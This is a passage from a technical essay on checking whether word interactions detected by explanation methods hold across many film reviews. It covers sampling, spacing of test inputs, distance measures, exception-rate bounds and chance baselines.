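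On the treebank, with BERT as the classifier, the resulting scores for phrases had a correlation of 0.663 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.474 for scores based on examples from the corpus. Corpus examples work better for single words because they are common enough. For words, Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier, and on a set of Yelp reviews the corpus method did slightly better, at 0.729 against 0.697. Sampling the neighbouring words also worked better than blanking them out. But a higher correlation with human ratings or another classifier's weights doesn't prove that a score describes BERT more accurately.

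To adapt this method to "not" and "bad", a researcher would compute the second difference in each sampled context and keep all 20 values. The language model generates words that fit the pair, so the texts are more natural than random ones but also repeat the words that usually appear with the pair. They also cover only the kinds of sentence in the language model's training corpus.

### Choosing between realism and control

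The two kinds of context can give different answers even when both tests are done correctly. Suppose "not" and "bad" have a positive joint effect except when "bland" is nearby. If "bland" occurs in 1 per cent of randomly chosen texts, inserting the pair into such texts will produce a positive effect in 99 per cent of them. But people write "not so much bad as bland", so "bland" might occur in 15 per cent of the reviews that contain the pair naturally. The effect would then be positive in only 85 per cent of those reviews, so a claim that it is positive in at least 90 per cent of cases would pass the first test but fail the second.

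Since the claim is about film reviews, the researcher should judge it by the natural sample. Inserted pairs are more useful for explaining the exceptions, because the researcher can change one part of the context at a time. They are also the only option when there are too few natural examples, but the researcher should then name the backgrounds in the claim, for example "in reviews that originally contained neither word".

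Koo and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several kinds of background. Their results barely changed across the seven kinds they tried, but they suggest this may not hold elsewhere because their data were unusually diverse. The laboratory had designed the RNA sequences so that every possible combination of nine letters occurred at least 16 times, and almost any random sequence therefore resembles the data. Random strings of words do not resemble reviews, so results for text could depend much more on the background.

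### Reducing a large pool to a test set

A common pair may occur in thousands of reviews, so the researcher has to choose which reviews to test. The simplest choice is a random sample, which gives every review the same chance of selection and makes the share of positive effects in the sample an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool. With 100 reviews and a true share of 90 per cent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A random sample may contain no examples of a rare context. If 1 per cent of the pool consists of reviews of silent films, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none.

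Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each one. Suppose 80 per cent of the pool is positive reviews and 20 per cent is negative, and the researcher tests 50 of each. The joint effect is positive in 48 of the positive reviews and 30 of the negative ones. Combining the samples gives 78 per cent. Weighting the groups by their share of the pool gives 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 89 per cent, which is the correct estimate. The separate figures also show that the joint effect is positive less often in negative reviews, which the total conceals.

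The groups have to be based on something that affects the model's output. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented medical example with two features, age and family history of a disease. On average, age seems more important. But for young patients with a strong family history both features matter, for older patients neither does, and for everyone else only age does. Grouping the patients by sex would not reveal this pattern. CohEx looks for groups by repeatedly redrawing them until the explanations within each group are similar. This is a good way to describe a model, but a test needs groups fixed in advance, because groups chosen for their similar explanations will show agreement even if it is accidental.

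Reviews are easy to group by topic or source. Grouping them by predicted class is less straightforward, because "not" and "bad" themselves affect the prediction. A review may be in the negative group because the pair failed to raise its score. It is better to group reviews by the model's output with both words hidden, since that output depends only on the context.

Another approach is to pick prototypes, inputs that are typical of the pool. The k-medoids method chooses k reviews so that the total distance from every review to its nearest chosen one is as small as possible. This ensures that the main kinds of review are represented. But a prototype sits near the middle of its cluster, and the cases where an interaction reverses may lie at the edges. The prototypes also don't reflect how common each kind of review is unless the researcher weights them by cluster size, and the result depends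 on the distance measure.

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME proposed a different method, submodular pick. It explains every input in the pool, weights each feature by its overall importance, and then adds inputs one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most weight not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. The method is meant to give people a varied set of explanations to read, but it has a serious flaw for choosing test inputs: it favours those where the explanation assigns importance to many features. A review in which "not" and "bad" have no joint effect adds nothing to the coverage of that pair, so the method is less likely to choose it.

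Distribution compression selects a small subset meant to resemble the whole pool. For example, kernel thinning can reduce 10,000 reviews to 100 by repeatedly splitting them into halves that are as similar as possible, using a kernel, a function that scores how alike two reviews are. The error in an average is on the order of 1/√100, or 0.1, for a random subset of 100, but can be close to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, with kernel thinning, apart from logarithmic factors.

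That guarantee covers only quantities that vary smoothly with the kernel's measure of similarity, and the sign of an interaction might not do so. "Not bad, and never bland" and "not so much bad as bland" share most of their words. Many kernels would therefore treat them as nearly the same, although the interaction could have opposite signs in the two phrases. The chosen reviews are also not independent, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply. For a first test of one pair, a stratified random sample is easier to defend. Compression makes more sense when each test takes a lot of computation, as with a large language model and a long text.

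### Selection errors

No method of choosing a subset can repair a biased pool. A pool is often biased because it includes the review that suggested the claim. A 16-word review contains 120 pairs of words, and a researcher who reports the strongest has picked a pair whose effect is unusually large in that review. Counting the review as a test therefore adds a guaranteed success. Suppose five of ten new reviews agree with the claim. Adding the original makes it 6 of 11, and adding four lightly edited copies that also agree makes it 10 of 15. The share has risen from 50 to 67 per cent with no new evidence. Any other reviews the researcher used to refine the claim, for example to decide how far apart the two words may be, also bias the pool.

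A more damaging error is to keep only the inputs where a detector found the interaction, as Mahé's sign test does. Tsang and colleagues detected CACGTG 94 times in their DNA test set, always with a positive attribution. Suppose another 306 test sequences contained CACGTG without a detection, and a direct calculation found a positive effect in half of them and a negative effect in the other half. The effect would then be positive in 247 of the 400 sequences, or 62 per cent. The number of detections also depends on the detector's settings. Tsang and colleagues had to relax Mahé's stopping rule for this model before Mahé detected the interaction.

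The remedy is to select inputs by their content. The pool includes every review with "not" before "bad", and the researcher computes the second difference in each one tested. This takes four runs of the model for each review and doesn't require a detector. The researcher keeps effects close to zero in the results because they are evidence against the claim that the interaction holds in those contexts.

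Filters based on the model's output cause similar problems. Toneyan and Koo kept only genes with high predicted activity, then selected 203 of the remaining sequences (4.5 per cent), mostly from the extremes. This makes the contrast between the three kinds of context clear, but the results may not describe the other 95.5 per cent. Tsang and colleagues used even stricter filters when they asked people to compare explanations with and without an interaction. They showed only sentences of 5 to 12 words that the model had classified correctly and in which the interaction and the single-word scores had different signs. People preferred the explanation with the interaction for 65 per cent of the 40 sentences. The figure might be quite different for sentences the model gets wrong, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

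Drawing every input from one corpus is a harder mistake to notice, because nothing within the corpus looks wrong. Koo and colleagues found that the letters G and C near one end of a sequence strengthened the predicted binding in nearly all of 244 experiments. They do not know why, but several steps of the laboratory procedure could have caused it. Test sequences from the same experiments would share this quirk, so the effect would look like a general fact about binding. Film reviews could have similar quirks. If reviews on one site often end with "not bad, 7/10", the model may have learned an interaction that involves the rating, and every test on that site's reviews would seem to confirm an interaction between "not" and "bad" alone.

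A corpus can also lack the contexts in which an interaction changes. The main dataset in the study by Koo and colleagues was designed to contain mostly RNA that folds very little, so they needed an older dataset, with hairpins, to train and examine the network in which they found the difference between loop and stem. Using two corpora helps most when the results are reported separately. Tsang and colleagues give one combined set of figures for the treebank and IMDB, so readers can't see whether a pair behaved differently in single sentences and in text from longer reviews.

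### A sampling plan for "not" and "bad"

The following plan tests the claim that the second difference in log odds is positive in at least 90 per cent of film reviews where "not" comes before "bad". The pool sizes are invented, but the steps would be the same for other sizes.

1. **Build the pool.** Collect 30,000 reviews that the model did not see in training, 10,000 each from newspapers, a review site and a discussion forum. Set aside a random 3,000 for refining the claim, along with the review that suggested it. About 27,000 remain.
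2. **Select by words alone.** Keep every review with "not" before "bad", at any distance. Suppose there are 2,700. Remove copies and reviews too close to the original or to one another, which might leave 2,400.
3. **Form the groups.** Hide both words in each of the 2,400 reviews and run the model once. Divide the reviews by source and by whether this output is positive or negative, which makes six groups.
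4. **Draw the sample.** Choose 50 reviews at random from each group, or all of them if a group has fewer. This gives up to 300 reviews. If the effect reverses in 5 per cent of a large group, the chance that its 50 reviews include no reversal is about 8 per cent.
5. **Measure the effect.** Step 3 already supplied the output with both words hidden, so each review needs only three more runs, or 900 in total. Keep all 300 results, including those near zero. With the 2,400 runs from step 3, the test has used 3,300, fewer than the 5,000 that Mahé uses to explain one input.
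6. **Check the matching by hand.** Read 10 reviews from each group and note whether "not" really applies to "bad". Report the results for both kinds, but do not drop any reviews, because the claim covers them all.
7. **Weight the results.** Multiply each group's share of positive effects by the group's share of the 2,400 reviews, and add the six products. Report the six separate shares as well.
8. **Investigate the exceptions.** Take up to 20 reviews with a negative effect and have a language model rewrite the 10 words nearest the pair, 20 times for each review. At four runs per version, this takes 1,600 runs. If the effect usually becomes positive, the nearby words probably caused the reversal. If it stays negative, the cause is more likely to be farther away in the review.
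9. **Try the pair in new reviews.** Choose 100 reviews with neither word and replace one adjective in each with "not bad", where the grammar allows it. This takes another 400 runs. Report the share separately from the one in step 7, since it describes reviews in which nobody chose to write "not bad".

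## How far apart the test inputs should be

The sampling plan removes reviews that are too close to the original or to one another, but it doesn't set a minimum distance. A test review inside Mahé's neighbourhood, within a distance ε of the original, is much like another of the variants used to produce the original explanation, so a positive effect there mostly repeats the first result. Likewise, two test reviews within ε of each other largely repeat each other.

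Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured how misleading this can be in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, using a model that estimates the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite and environmental data. The model had an R² of 0.50 when tested on single squares of forest left out of training, but neighbouring squares, which tend to hold similar forest, were still in the training data. When they also removed all training squares within 50 km of the test square, R² fell to about 0.15, and with a gap of more than 100 km it was almost zero. They call nearby squares pseudoreplicates, because they look like new observations but aren't independent of the old ones.

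### Mahé's spacing rule

Tsang and colleagues require representative instances, the inputs that stand for the range of the claim, to lie more than ε from one another on average. They set ε equal to σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian kernel that gives closer variants more weight. A wider kernel therefore means a larger neighbourhood and calls for test inputs that are farther apart. These are the values they report, with the ratio of average distance to radius added:

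| Model | Distance measure | Radius ε | Average distance between inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Edit | 16 | 24.8 | 1.55 |
| Translation | Edit | 6 | 10.5 | 1.75 |
| DNA binding | Cosine | 0.35 | 0.408 | 1.17 |
| Images | Cosine | 0.4 | 0.663 | 1.66 |

All four models satisfy the rule, but the DNA model does so by only 17 per cent. Tsang and colleagues convert features such as DNA letters to on-off values, one for each possible letter at each position. In that form, the cosine distance between two sequences of equal length is the share of positions at which they differ. The sequences have 36 letters, so the radius corresponds to 12.6 differing letters and the average distance to 14.7, only about two more. Random sequences would differ at about 27 positions, so either these sequences are unusually alike or Tsang and colleagues calculated the distance in some other way.

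The sentiment radius has a different problem. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, presumably counted in words here. Two texts of at most 16 words are at most 16 edits apart, because 16 edits can replace every word. The treebank sentences average 15.9 words, so many of them lie in each other's neighbourhoods regardless of content. Longer sentences, probably from the IMDB reviews, must account for much of the average of 24.8.

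That average also seems to describe the whole test set, not just the sentences that contain a given interaction. The difference could be larger for images, where all 40 composites for an interaction contain the same pasted patches.

A small ε also makes the rule easy to satisfy. Tsang and colleagues recommend tuning σ to the task, and when they tested the surrogate's fit, they tried 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 times the average distance between test inputs. If they chose the radii in the table this way, the average distance must have been at least ε, whichever inputs they tested.

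Research on LIME, which uses a similar kernel, hasn't found a natural value for the kernel's width. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, note that the version of LIME for tabular data uses 0.75 without explanation, and that on a wine dataset a width of 0.1 reduced every score to zero. A researcher should therefore fix ε when computing the explanation and use the same value when spacing the test inputs.

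### What an average distance can hide

Suppose ten reviews form two groups of five. Reviews in the same group are 1 edit apart, and reviews in different groups are 30 edits apart. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are within a group and 25 are between groups, so the average distance is

(20 × 1 + 25 × 30) / 45 = 17.1.

This is more than 16, so the reviews satisfy Mahé's rule for the sentiment model. But each group consists of slight variations on one review, so the ten reviews supply about two contexts. If "not" and "bad" have a positive joint effect in all ten, the evidence is closer to two successes out of two than to ten out of ten. The median distance of 30 is even more misleading.

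The rule also doesn't account for how far the test inputs are from the original input. If one of the two groups consists of edited copies of the review that suggested the claim, only the other group tests the claim in a new context.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, provide a measure of overlap that exposes the problem. Let each of m inputs have a neighbourhood with probability density pᵢ. Their disjointedness factor is

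ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(x)² ) dx.

The factor ρ equals 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m when none overlap, so ρ² runs from 1 to m and roughly counts the distinct neighbourhoods. In the example, if the five neighbourhoods in each group are identical and the two groups don't overlap, each group contributes √(5/10) to the integral, so ρ = 2√0.5 = √2 and ρ² = 2. Li and colleagues use the factor to bound the error of local explanations on new data. It would be hard to calculate for real reviews, but simpler rules can serve the same purpose.

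### Stricter spacing rules

The most direct replacement is a minimum distance. Every test review must be more than ε from the original and from every other test review, so that no review is in another's neighbourhood. Two neighbourhoods can still overlap unless their reviews are more than 2ε apart. For the sentiment model that means more than 32 edits, which is impossible for two texts of 32 words or fewer, so ε is the more practical minimum.

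Greedy farthest-point selection finds a well-spaced set of inputs in a large pool. It starts from one input, here the original review, and adds the review farthest from it. Each later step adds the review whose nearest chosen review is farthest away. *Representative Selection in Non Metric Datasets* describes a 2015 version that stops when every remaining input is within a distance ε of a chosen one. The chosen reviews are then all more than ε apart.

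*Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (2026) restates a guarantee that Gonzalez proved in 1985. If r is the largest distance from any review to its nearest chosen one after k choices, then r is at most twice what the best possible k choices would give. The proof starts from the review at distance r. It was available at every step but never chosen, so each chosen review must have been at least r from the earlier ones. It and the chosen reviews are therefore k + 1 reviews that are all at least r apart. In any other selection of k reviews, two of these k + 1 must have the same nearest selected review, which must be at least r/2 from one of them. *Cold PAWS* (2023) adds that the smallest distance between chosen inputs is also within a factor of two of the best possible.

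One weakness of the method is that the farthest input is very likely to be an outlier, as *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) points out. In a pool of reviews, it might be a page of HTML or a review in Spanish. The paper proposes drawing a small random sample from the farthest inputs instead. Unusual reviews are still overrepresented, so the share of positive effects among the chosen inputs doesn't estimate the share in the pool. The method is better for finding reversals than for measuring how common they are.

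For measurement, a simpler method is to go through the stratified random sample in random order, skipping any review within ε of one already kept. Computing the distances between all 44,850 pairs in a sample of 300 reviews takes no runs of the model. This method also favours isolated reviews, though less strongly, so each kept review should be weighted by the number of reviews it represents.

Removing near-duplicates is a weaker version of the same idea, with a threshold well below ε. Any test should include it. It removes reposted reviews and copies with a corrected typo, but leaves in reviews that are moderately similar.

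The last option is to keep every review, group those that are close together, and report the number of clusters as the effective sample size. Ploton and colleagues divided their forest data into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across. In genomics, *mRNABench* groups genes that share an evolutionary origin by linking them in chains, so if A is related to B and B to C, all three go together. This is a conservative method, but it can merge inputs that have little in common. A hundred reviews, each 10 edits from the next, could form one cluster even though the first and last share no words.

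Counting clusters assumes that reviews in the same cluster always give the same result. Survey statisticians use a more general formula for n inputs in clusters of m:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For the ten reviews in groups of five, this gives 2 when r is 1, 3.3 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0. Without a reliable estimate of r, the number of clusters is the cautious choice.

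### How each distance measure can mislead

Spacing out the test inputs works only if the model tends to behave similarly in contexts that are close together. Edit, cosine, Euclidean and embedding distance all fail to meet this condition in some cases.

Edit distance treats every word as equally important. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still has the same meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" takes one edit and reverses the instruction. In the test texts, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, where 1 means identical sets of words, while faithful rewrites of the whole sentence had 0.06. Edit distance would therefore tend to treat a reversal as a near-duplicate and a paraphrase as a new context. Inserting "bland" is also one edit, and it might change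 the sign of the interaction between "not" and "bad". Before dropping a near-duplicate, a researcher should compute its second difference and record any change of sign, even though the two reviews count as one context.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For text, the vectors are often word counts, which ignore word order. "Not bad but bland" and "bland but not bad" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero, although the first is a complaint and the second is faint praise. LIME applies cosine distance to a vector that records which of a text's distinct words are kept and which are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau show that deleting a share t of those words always gives a distance of 1 − √(1 − t), so deleting "not" moves a review as far as deleting "the".

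Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, is common for images, where each pixel is a coordinate. *E-LPIPS* (2019) notes that this distance can be large between a picture and a copy shifted by one pixel, even though the two look the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports that blurring an image changes its appearance a great deal but leaves it only a small Euclidean distance from the original.

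Embedding distance is the distance, usually cosine, between the vectors (embeddings) that a neural network produces for two texts. It can be small for paraphrases that share few words, but it is often small for a sentence and its negation too. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth had a tie. The models did better across a larger set of sentence pairs. Among pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77 per cent of cases.

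Some of this failure comes from the choice of examples, because a negation usually shares more words with the original than a paraphrase does. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best models ranked the paraphrase as more similar 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The model in the software under study was close to chance on a broader version of this test. A radius chosen for one embedding model also can't be reused for another. For sentences that people judged to have little in common, most of Cao's models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that these similarities can be arbitrary for some linear models, because they depend on how training penalised large weights.

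Tsang and colleagues say that their results "were not very sensitive to the exact choice of valid distance metric", but they give no figures. This is plausible within one neighbourhood. Hiding k of a sentence's n distinct words gives an edit distance of k and a cosine distance of 1 − √(1 − k/n). Both increase with k, so they rank the variants in the same order and only the weights differ. Between different reviews, the two measures can give opposite results. For example, "not bad but bland" and "bland but not bad" have a cosine distance of 0 because they contain the same words, but their word-level edit distance is 4, the maximum for two four-word phrases.

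A proper test would repeat the analysis with edit distance, word-count cosine and at least one embedding distance. Each radius should cover the same share of the pool, since otherwise the size of the neighbourhood changes along with the distance measure. The researcher would then compare the interactions detected, their signs, and the number of clusters among the test inputs, which is likely to differ most. If the researcher computes the second differences directly from the model on a fixed set of reviews, their signs cannot change with the distance measure, because that calculation doesn't use one.

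### When all the distances are nearly equal

Distances can also become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives this for two random points with m independent coordinates. The squared Euclidean distance is a sum of m terms, one for each coordinate, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average distance is therefore about √(mμ), which grows with m, while the standard deviation of the distance stays near s/(2√μ). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

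s / (2μ√m).

If each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, μ is 2 and s is √8. With 300 coordinates, the average distance is about 24.5 and the standard deviation is about 1, or 4 per cent of the average. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, simulated 10,000 such distances. None was below 20, and most were around 25. This clustering around the average is called the concentration of distances.

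Because of concentration, the meaning of a ratio like the DNA model's 1.17 depends on the number of coordinates. When the average distance is 1.17 times the radius, about 40 per cent of pairs lie within the radius with three normal coordinates, but almost none do with 300. With 300 coordinates, nearly every pair passes the spacing rule at a radius of 20 and almost none pass at 28. Tsang and colleagues report only averages, so the share of their pairs that lay within ε is unknown.

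Distances in real data usually concentrate less, because the coordinates depend on one another. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets vary in far fewer ways than their number of coordinates suggests, which weakens the effect considerably. Nielsen and colleagues did not find concentration in every comparison of language model representations. Even when distances do concentrate, the nearest neighbour can still be the right one. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes simulated data in which the relative gap between the nearest and farthest points vanishes, but a point's true neighbour very probably remains its closest.

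A histogram of all pairwise distances shows which situation applies. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) associates a single narrow peak with concentration and several peaks with separate clusters. The histogram for the ten reviews in two groups would have peaks at 1 and 30, with almost no distances near the average of 17.1.

### Plotting agreement against distance

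Dividing the test inputs into near and far at a single radius can hide a gradual change that a plot would show. The horizontal axis shows each test review's distance from the original, measured with "not" and "bad" hidden in both so that only the context counts. The vertical axis shows the share of reviews in each distance band whose second difference has the same sign as the original's. Ploton and colleagues drew a similar plot of R² against the distance between test and training data.

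The following invented results show three shapes that the curve might take, with the same number of reviews in each band:

| Edits from the original | Flat | Falling | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| 17–32 | 94% | 84% | 95% |
| 33–48 | 95% | 68% | 61% |
| 49–64 | 94% | 53% | 60% |

A flat, high curve supports the general claim, but only up to 64 edits. A curve that stays flat at 75 per cent means that the interaction has many exceptions and that this distance measure doesn't predict where they occur. The researcher could then try another measure, or compare the exceptions by topic, source or nearby words.

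A falling curve means that the finding is partly local. In the last band, the sign in the original review predicts the sign elsewhere only slightly better than chance. The overall share therefore depends on how far the sample reaches. It is 75.5 per cent across all four bands but 90.5 per cent across the first two, so a researcher who tested only the nearer reviews would accept the claim that the effect is positive in at least 90 per cent of cases. When the curve falls, the share in each band is more informative than the total.

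The stepped curve has almost the same overall share as the falling one, at 78 per cent, but it suggests a more specific cause because something changes at around 32 edits. The more distant reviews might come from another website, or be long enough to mention a second film. Reading reviews from both sides of the step should suggest a cause, which the researcher can test by changing only that one thing in the nearer reviews. A step exactly at ε would suggest that the interaction holds only in the original neighbourhood.

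Differences in review length can produce any of these declines when the measure is edit distance, because a 60-word review is at least 44 edits from a 16-word one. Repeating the plot with reviews of similar length shows whether the decline depends on the words themselves or only on how many there are. Few natural reviews lie within 16 edits of any given one, but edited copies of the original can fill the nearest band if the plot marks them separately. With only 20 reviews in a band, one review changes the share by 5 percentage points, so each point on the plot needs a confidence interval based on the number of clusters in its band.

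## Measuring agreement and comparing it with chance

Sign agreement is the share of test inputs containing the interacting features on which the interaction has its more common sign. If the second difference of "not" and "bad" is positive in 45 of 50 test reviews, sign agreement is 90 per cent. A second difference of exactly zero has neither sign but still counts in the total.

The majority sign comes from the test results, so it may differ from the sign of the original effect. Suppose the original effect was positive, and the 50 test reviews give 20 positive effects and 30 negative ones. The sign agreement is 60 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the reviews match the original sign. A researcher who predicted the sign in advance should report the share of reviews that match the prediction.

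### Mahé's results before any editing

In 2018, before making any edits, Tsang and colleagues counted the positive and negative attributions of interactions that Mahé detected in their models. They examined eight pairs of English words that made the translation model write *cet*. Every pair had a positive attribution in every sentence where Mahé detected it, including 38 sentences for "this, event", 33 for "this, article" and 19 for "this, effect".

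French grammar makes this result less surprising. French uses *cet* for "this" before a masculine noun that starts with a vowel sound, such as *événement*, *article* or *effet*, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A model that translates well has to follow this rule almost everywhere.

Sentiment has no rule as strict as this. The interaction between "not" and "good" was negative in all but seven of 213 sentences (96.7 per cent). The exceptions might include phrases such as "not only good but great", in which "not" doesn't deny that the film is good. The interaction between "not" and "miss" was positive in 97.7 per cent of 133 sentences. The interaction for the DNA motif CACGTG was positive in all 94 detections.

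Some of the consistent signs were unexpected. The interactions "too, bad" and "only, worse" were positive in the sentiment model, which Tsang and colleagues regard as misbehaviour. But the two words in each pair may both be negative and overlap in their effect, as "bad" and "awful" did in the invented example. "Bad, worst" was also positive, in 95.5 per cent of 44 sentences, even though both words are clearly negative. To test whether the model treats "too bad" as positive, one would compare its output for the whole phrase with its output when both words are hidden.

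The consistency doesn't seem to depend much on Mahé's design. Tsang and colleagues ran two other methods on the same sentiment interactions: a linear model with a product term for every pair of words, and a tree-based model with pairwise terms. They say Mahé's advantage over both was smaller before editing than after.

These figures probably overstate how consistent a typical interaction is. The longer list of sentiment pairs is explicitly a list of examples with consistent polarities, and Tsang and colleagues say they found context-free interactions by exhaustive search. They don't say how many pairs they checked and left out.

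### How many exceptions a count leaves possible

A run of 38 positive results doesn't prove that exceptions never occur. If the true exception rate is p, the chance that n independent inputs include no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 38 inputs include no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate is 7.6 per cent. Any higher rate would produce at least one exception in more than 95 per cent of such samples. The quick approximation 3/n, where n is the number of inputs, gives 7.9 per cent. If a sample includes exceptions, the limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5 per cent.

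| Interaction | Inputs | Exceptions | Sign agreement | Upper limit on the exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this, event | 38 | 0 | 100% | 7.6% |
| this, effect | 19 | 0 | 100% | 14.6% |
| CACGTG | 94 | 0 | 100% | 3.1% |
| never, off | 36 | 0 | 100% | 8.0% |
| not, good | 213 | 7 | 96.7% | 6.1% |
| falls, flat | 169 | 4 | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| still, love | 103 | 2 | 98.1% | 6.0% |
| bad, worst | 44 | 2 | 95.5% | 13.6% |

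Ranking the pairs by sign agreement gives a different order from ranking them by the upper limit on their exception rate. "This, effect" agrees in all 19 sentences, but with so few sentences the true exception rate could still be as high as one in seven. "Not, good" has seven known exceptions, but its limit is much lower. "Bad, worst" agrees in 95.5 per cent of the cases tested, but the data do not support the claim that it agrees in at least 90 per cent of cases in general.

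The formula also gives the sample size in advance. To support a claim of at least 90 per cent, a researcher needs 29 inputs with no exceptions, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. A claim of at least 95 per cent needs 59 inputs with no exceptions, and a claim of at least 99 per cent needs 299.

All of these limits assume that the inputs are independent. If the 38 sentences with "this event" amount to only 10 distinct contexts, the limit rises from 7.6 to 25.9 per cent. Such repetition is plausible because one published example is "This event took place on 10 August 2008", and Wikipedia probably has many sentences that differ from it only in the date. The limits also apply only to inputs like those in the sample, which for Mahé's results are inputs in which it detected the interaction.

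In the sampling plan for "not" and "bad", each of the six groups has up to 50 reviews. For a group of 50 with no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate is 5.8 per cent. But each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so there is a fair chance that at least one of the six is wrong. To correct for this, the researcher can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/6, which raises the limit to 9.1 per cent. If all six groups have 50 reviews and no exceptions, the researcher can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the exception rate is below 9.1 per cent in every group.

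### How often signs agree by chance

An interaction that is equally likely to be positive or negative in each input can still have the same sign in all of them. With five inputs, five positives and five negatives each have probability 1/32, so the signs all agree with probability 1/16. For one pair of words chosen in advance, 1/16 would be weak evidence of consistency. If a researcher searches 200 pairs that each occur five times, about 12 will have the same sign every time by chance.

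A search of 200 candidates is small, with fewer candidates than there are word pairs in two 16-word reviews. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent, a candidate would have to agree across 13 inputs to count, because 200 × (1/2)¹² is 0.049.

Even when the signs are not unanimous, sign agreement is well above 50 per cent for random signs, because the majority is by definition the larger group:

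| Inputs with the interaction | Average sign agreement for random signs | Chance that all signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1/512 |
| 20 | 0.59 | about 1/500,000 |
| 50 | 0.56 | negligible |

Treating each sign as a fair coin flip can understate how often signs agree by chance. In a classifier whose score levels off at the extremes, any two negative words may tend to have a positive second difference, because the second word has less room to lower the score. Suppose that 75 per cent of all second differences are positive, whatever the words. Five signs then agree with probability 0.75⁵ + 0.25⁵, or 24 per cent, so about 48 of 200 pairs would have five matching signs. Those pairs would look context-free even though they behave like any average pair.

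A random-pair baseline measures this tendency. The researcher picks a few hundred random word pairs, matched to "not" and "bad" in frequency and distance apart, and computes their second differences in the same kinds of review. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If the second difference for "not" and "bad" is positive in 45 of 50 reviews, the chance of getting at least that many heads from 50 fair coin flips is about two in a billion. But if random pairs are positive 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least 45 positives from an ordinary pair is about 5 per cent.

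A stricter baseline repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*, found that networks have measurable interactions even before training, most of which involve a medium number of features. They attribute these interactions to noise in the untrained network's output and expect them to generalise poorly. If an untrained network gives "not, bad" the same sign in 90 per cent of reviews, the agreement in the trained network is not evidence that it learned anything about negation. The agreement could come from how the reviews are masked or how often other words repeat.

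Noise also tends to grow with the number of features in a group. The Harsanyi effect of a group of k features adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output had independent noise with standard deviation σ, the effect would have noise of 2^(k/2)σ, which is 2σ for a pair and 8σ for a group of six. Real outputs are not independent, but Li and Zhang found a similar pattern when they made small adversarial changes to pictures of handwritten digits to mislead the network. Their measure of sensitivity rose from 0.94 for pairs to 14.89 for groups of six. Medium-sized groups are also the most numerous, with 252 groups of five among ten features but only 45 pairs. Because larger groups are noisier, consistency in a group as large as CACGTG is more impressive than in a pair, and the fair comparison is with other groups of six letters.

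### Confirming the candidates from a search

The simplest protection against false finds is to test the candidates again on inputs that were not used in the search. The first set of reviews supplies a list of pairs and the sign of each, and the signs in the second set have to match. If 200 random candidates each occur in five reviews, about 12 survive the first round. The chance that a given survivor has the predicted sign in all of ten new reviews is 1/1,024, so the expected number of false finds falls to about 0.01.

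Requiring all ten signs to match also discards genuine interactions. A pair with the predicted sign in 97 per cent of reviews passes only 74 per cent of the time. Allowing one exception in ten raises that to 97 per cent, and the expected number of false finds is still only about 0.13. The new reviews must also be more than ε from the old ones.

When there are too few inputs for a second set, a researcher can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported finds that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each candidate, the researcher calculates the probability that random signs would agree at least as well as the observed ones, then sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest. With 200 candidates and a target of 10 per cent, the candidate in position i passes if its probability is at most 0.10 × i/200, and every candidate earlier in the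 list also passes.

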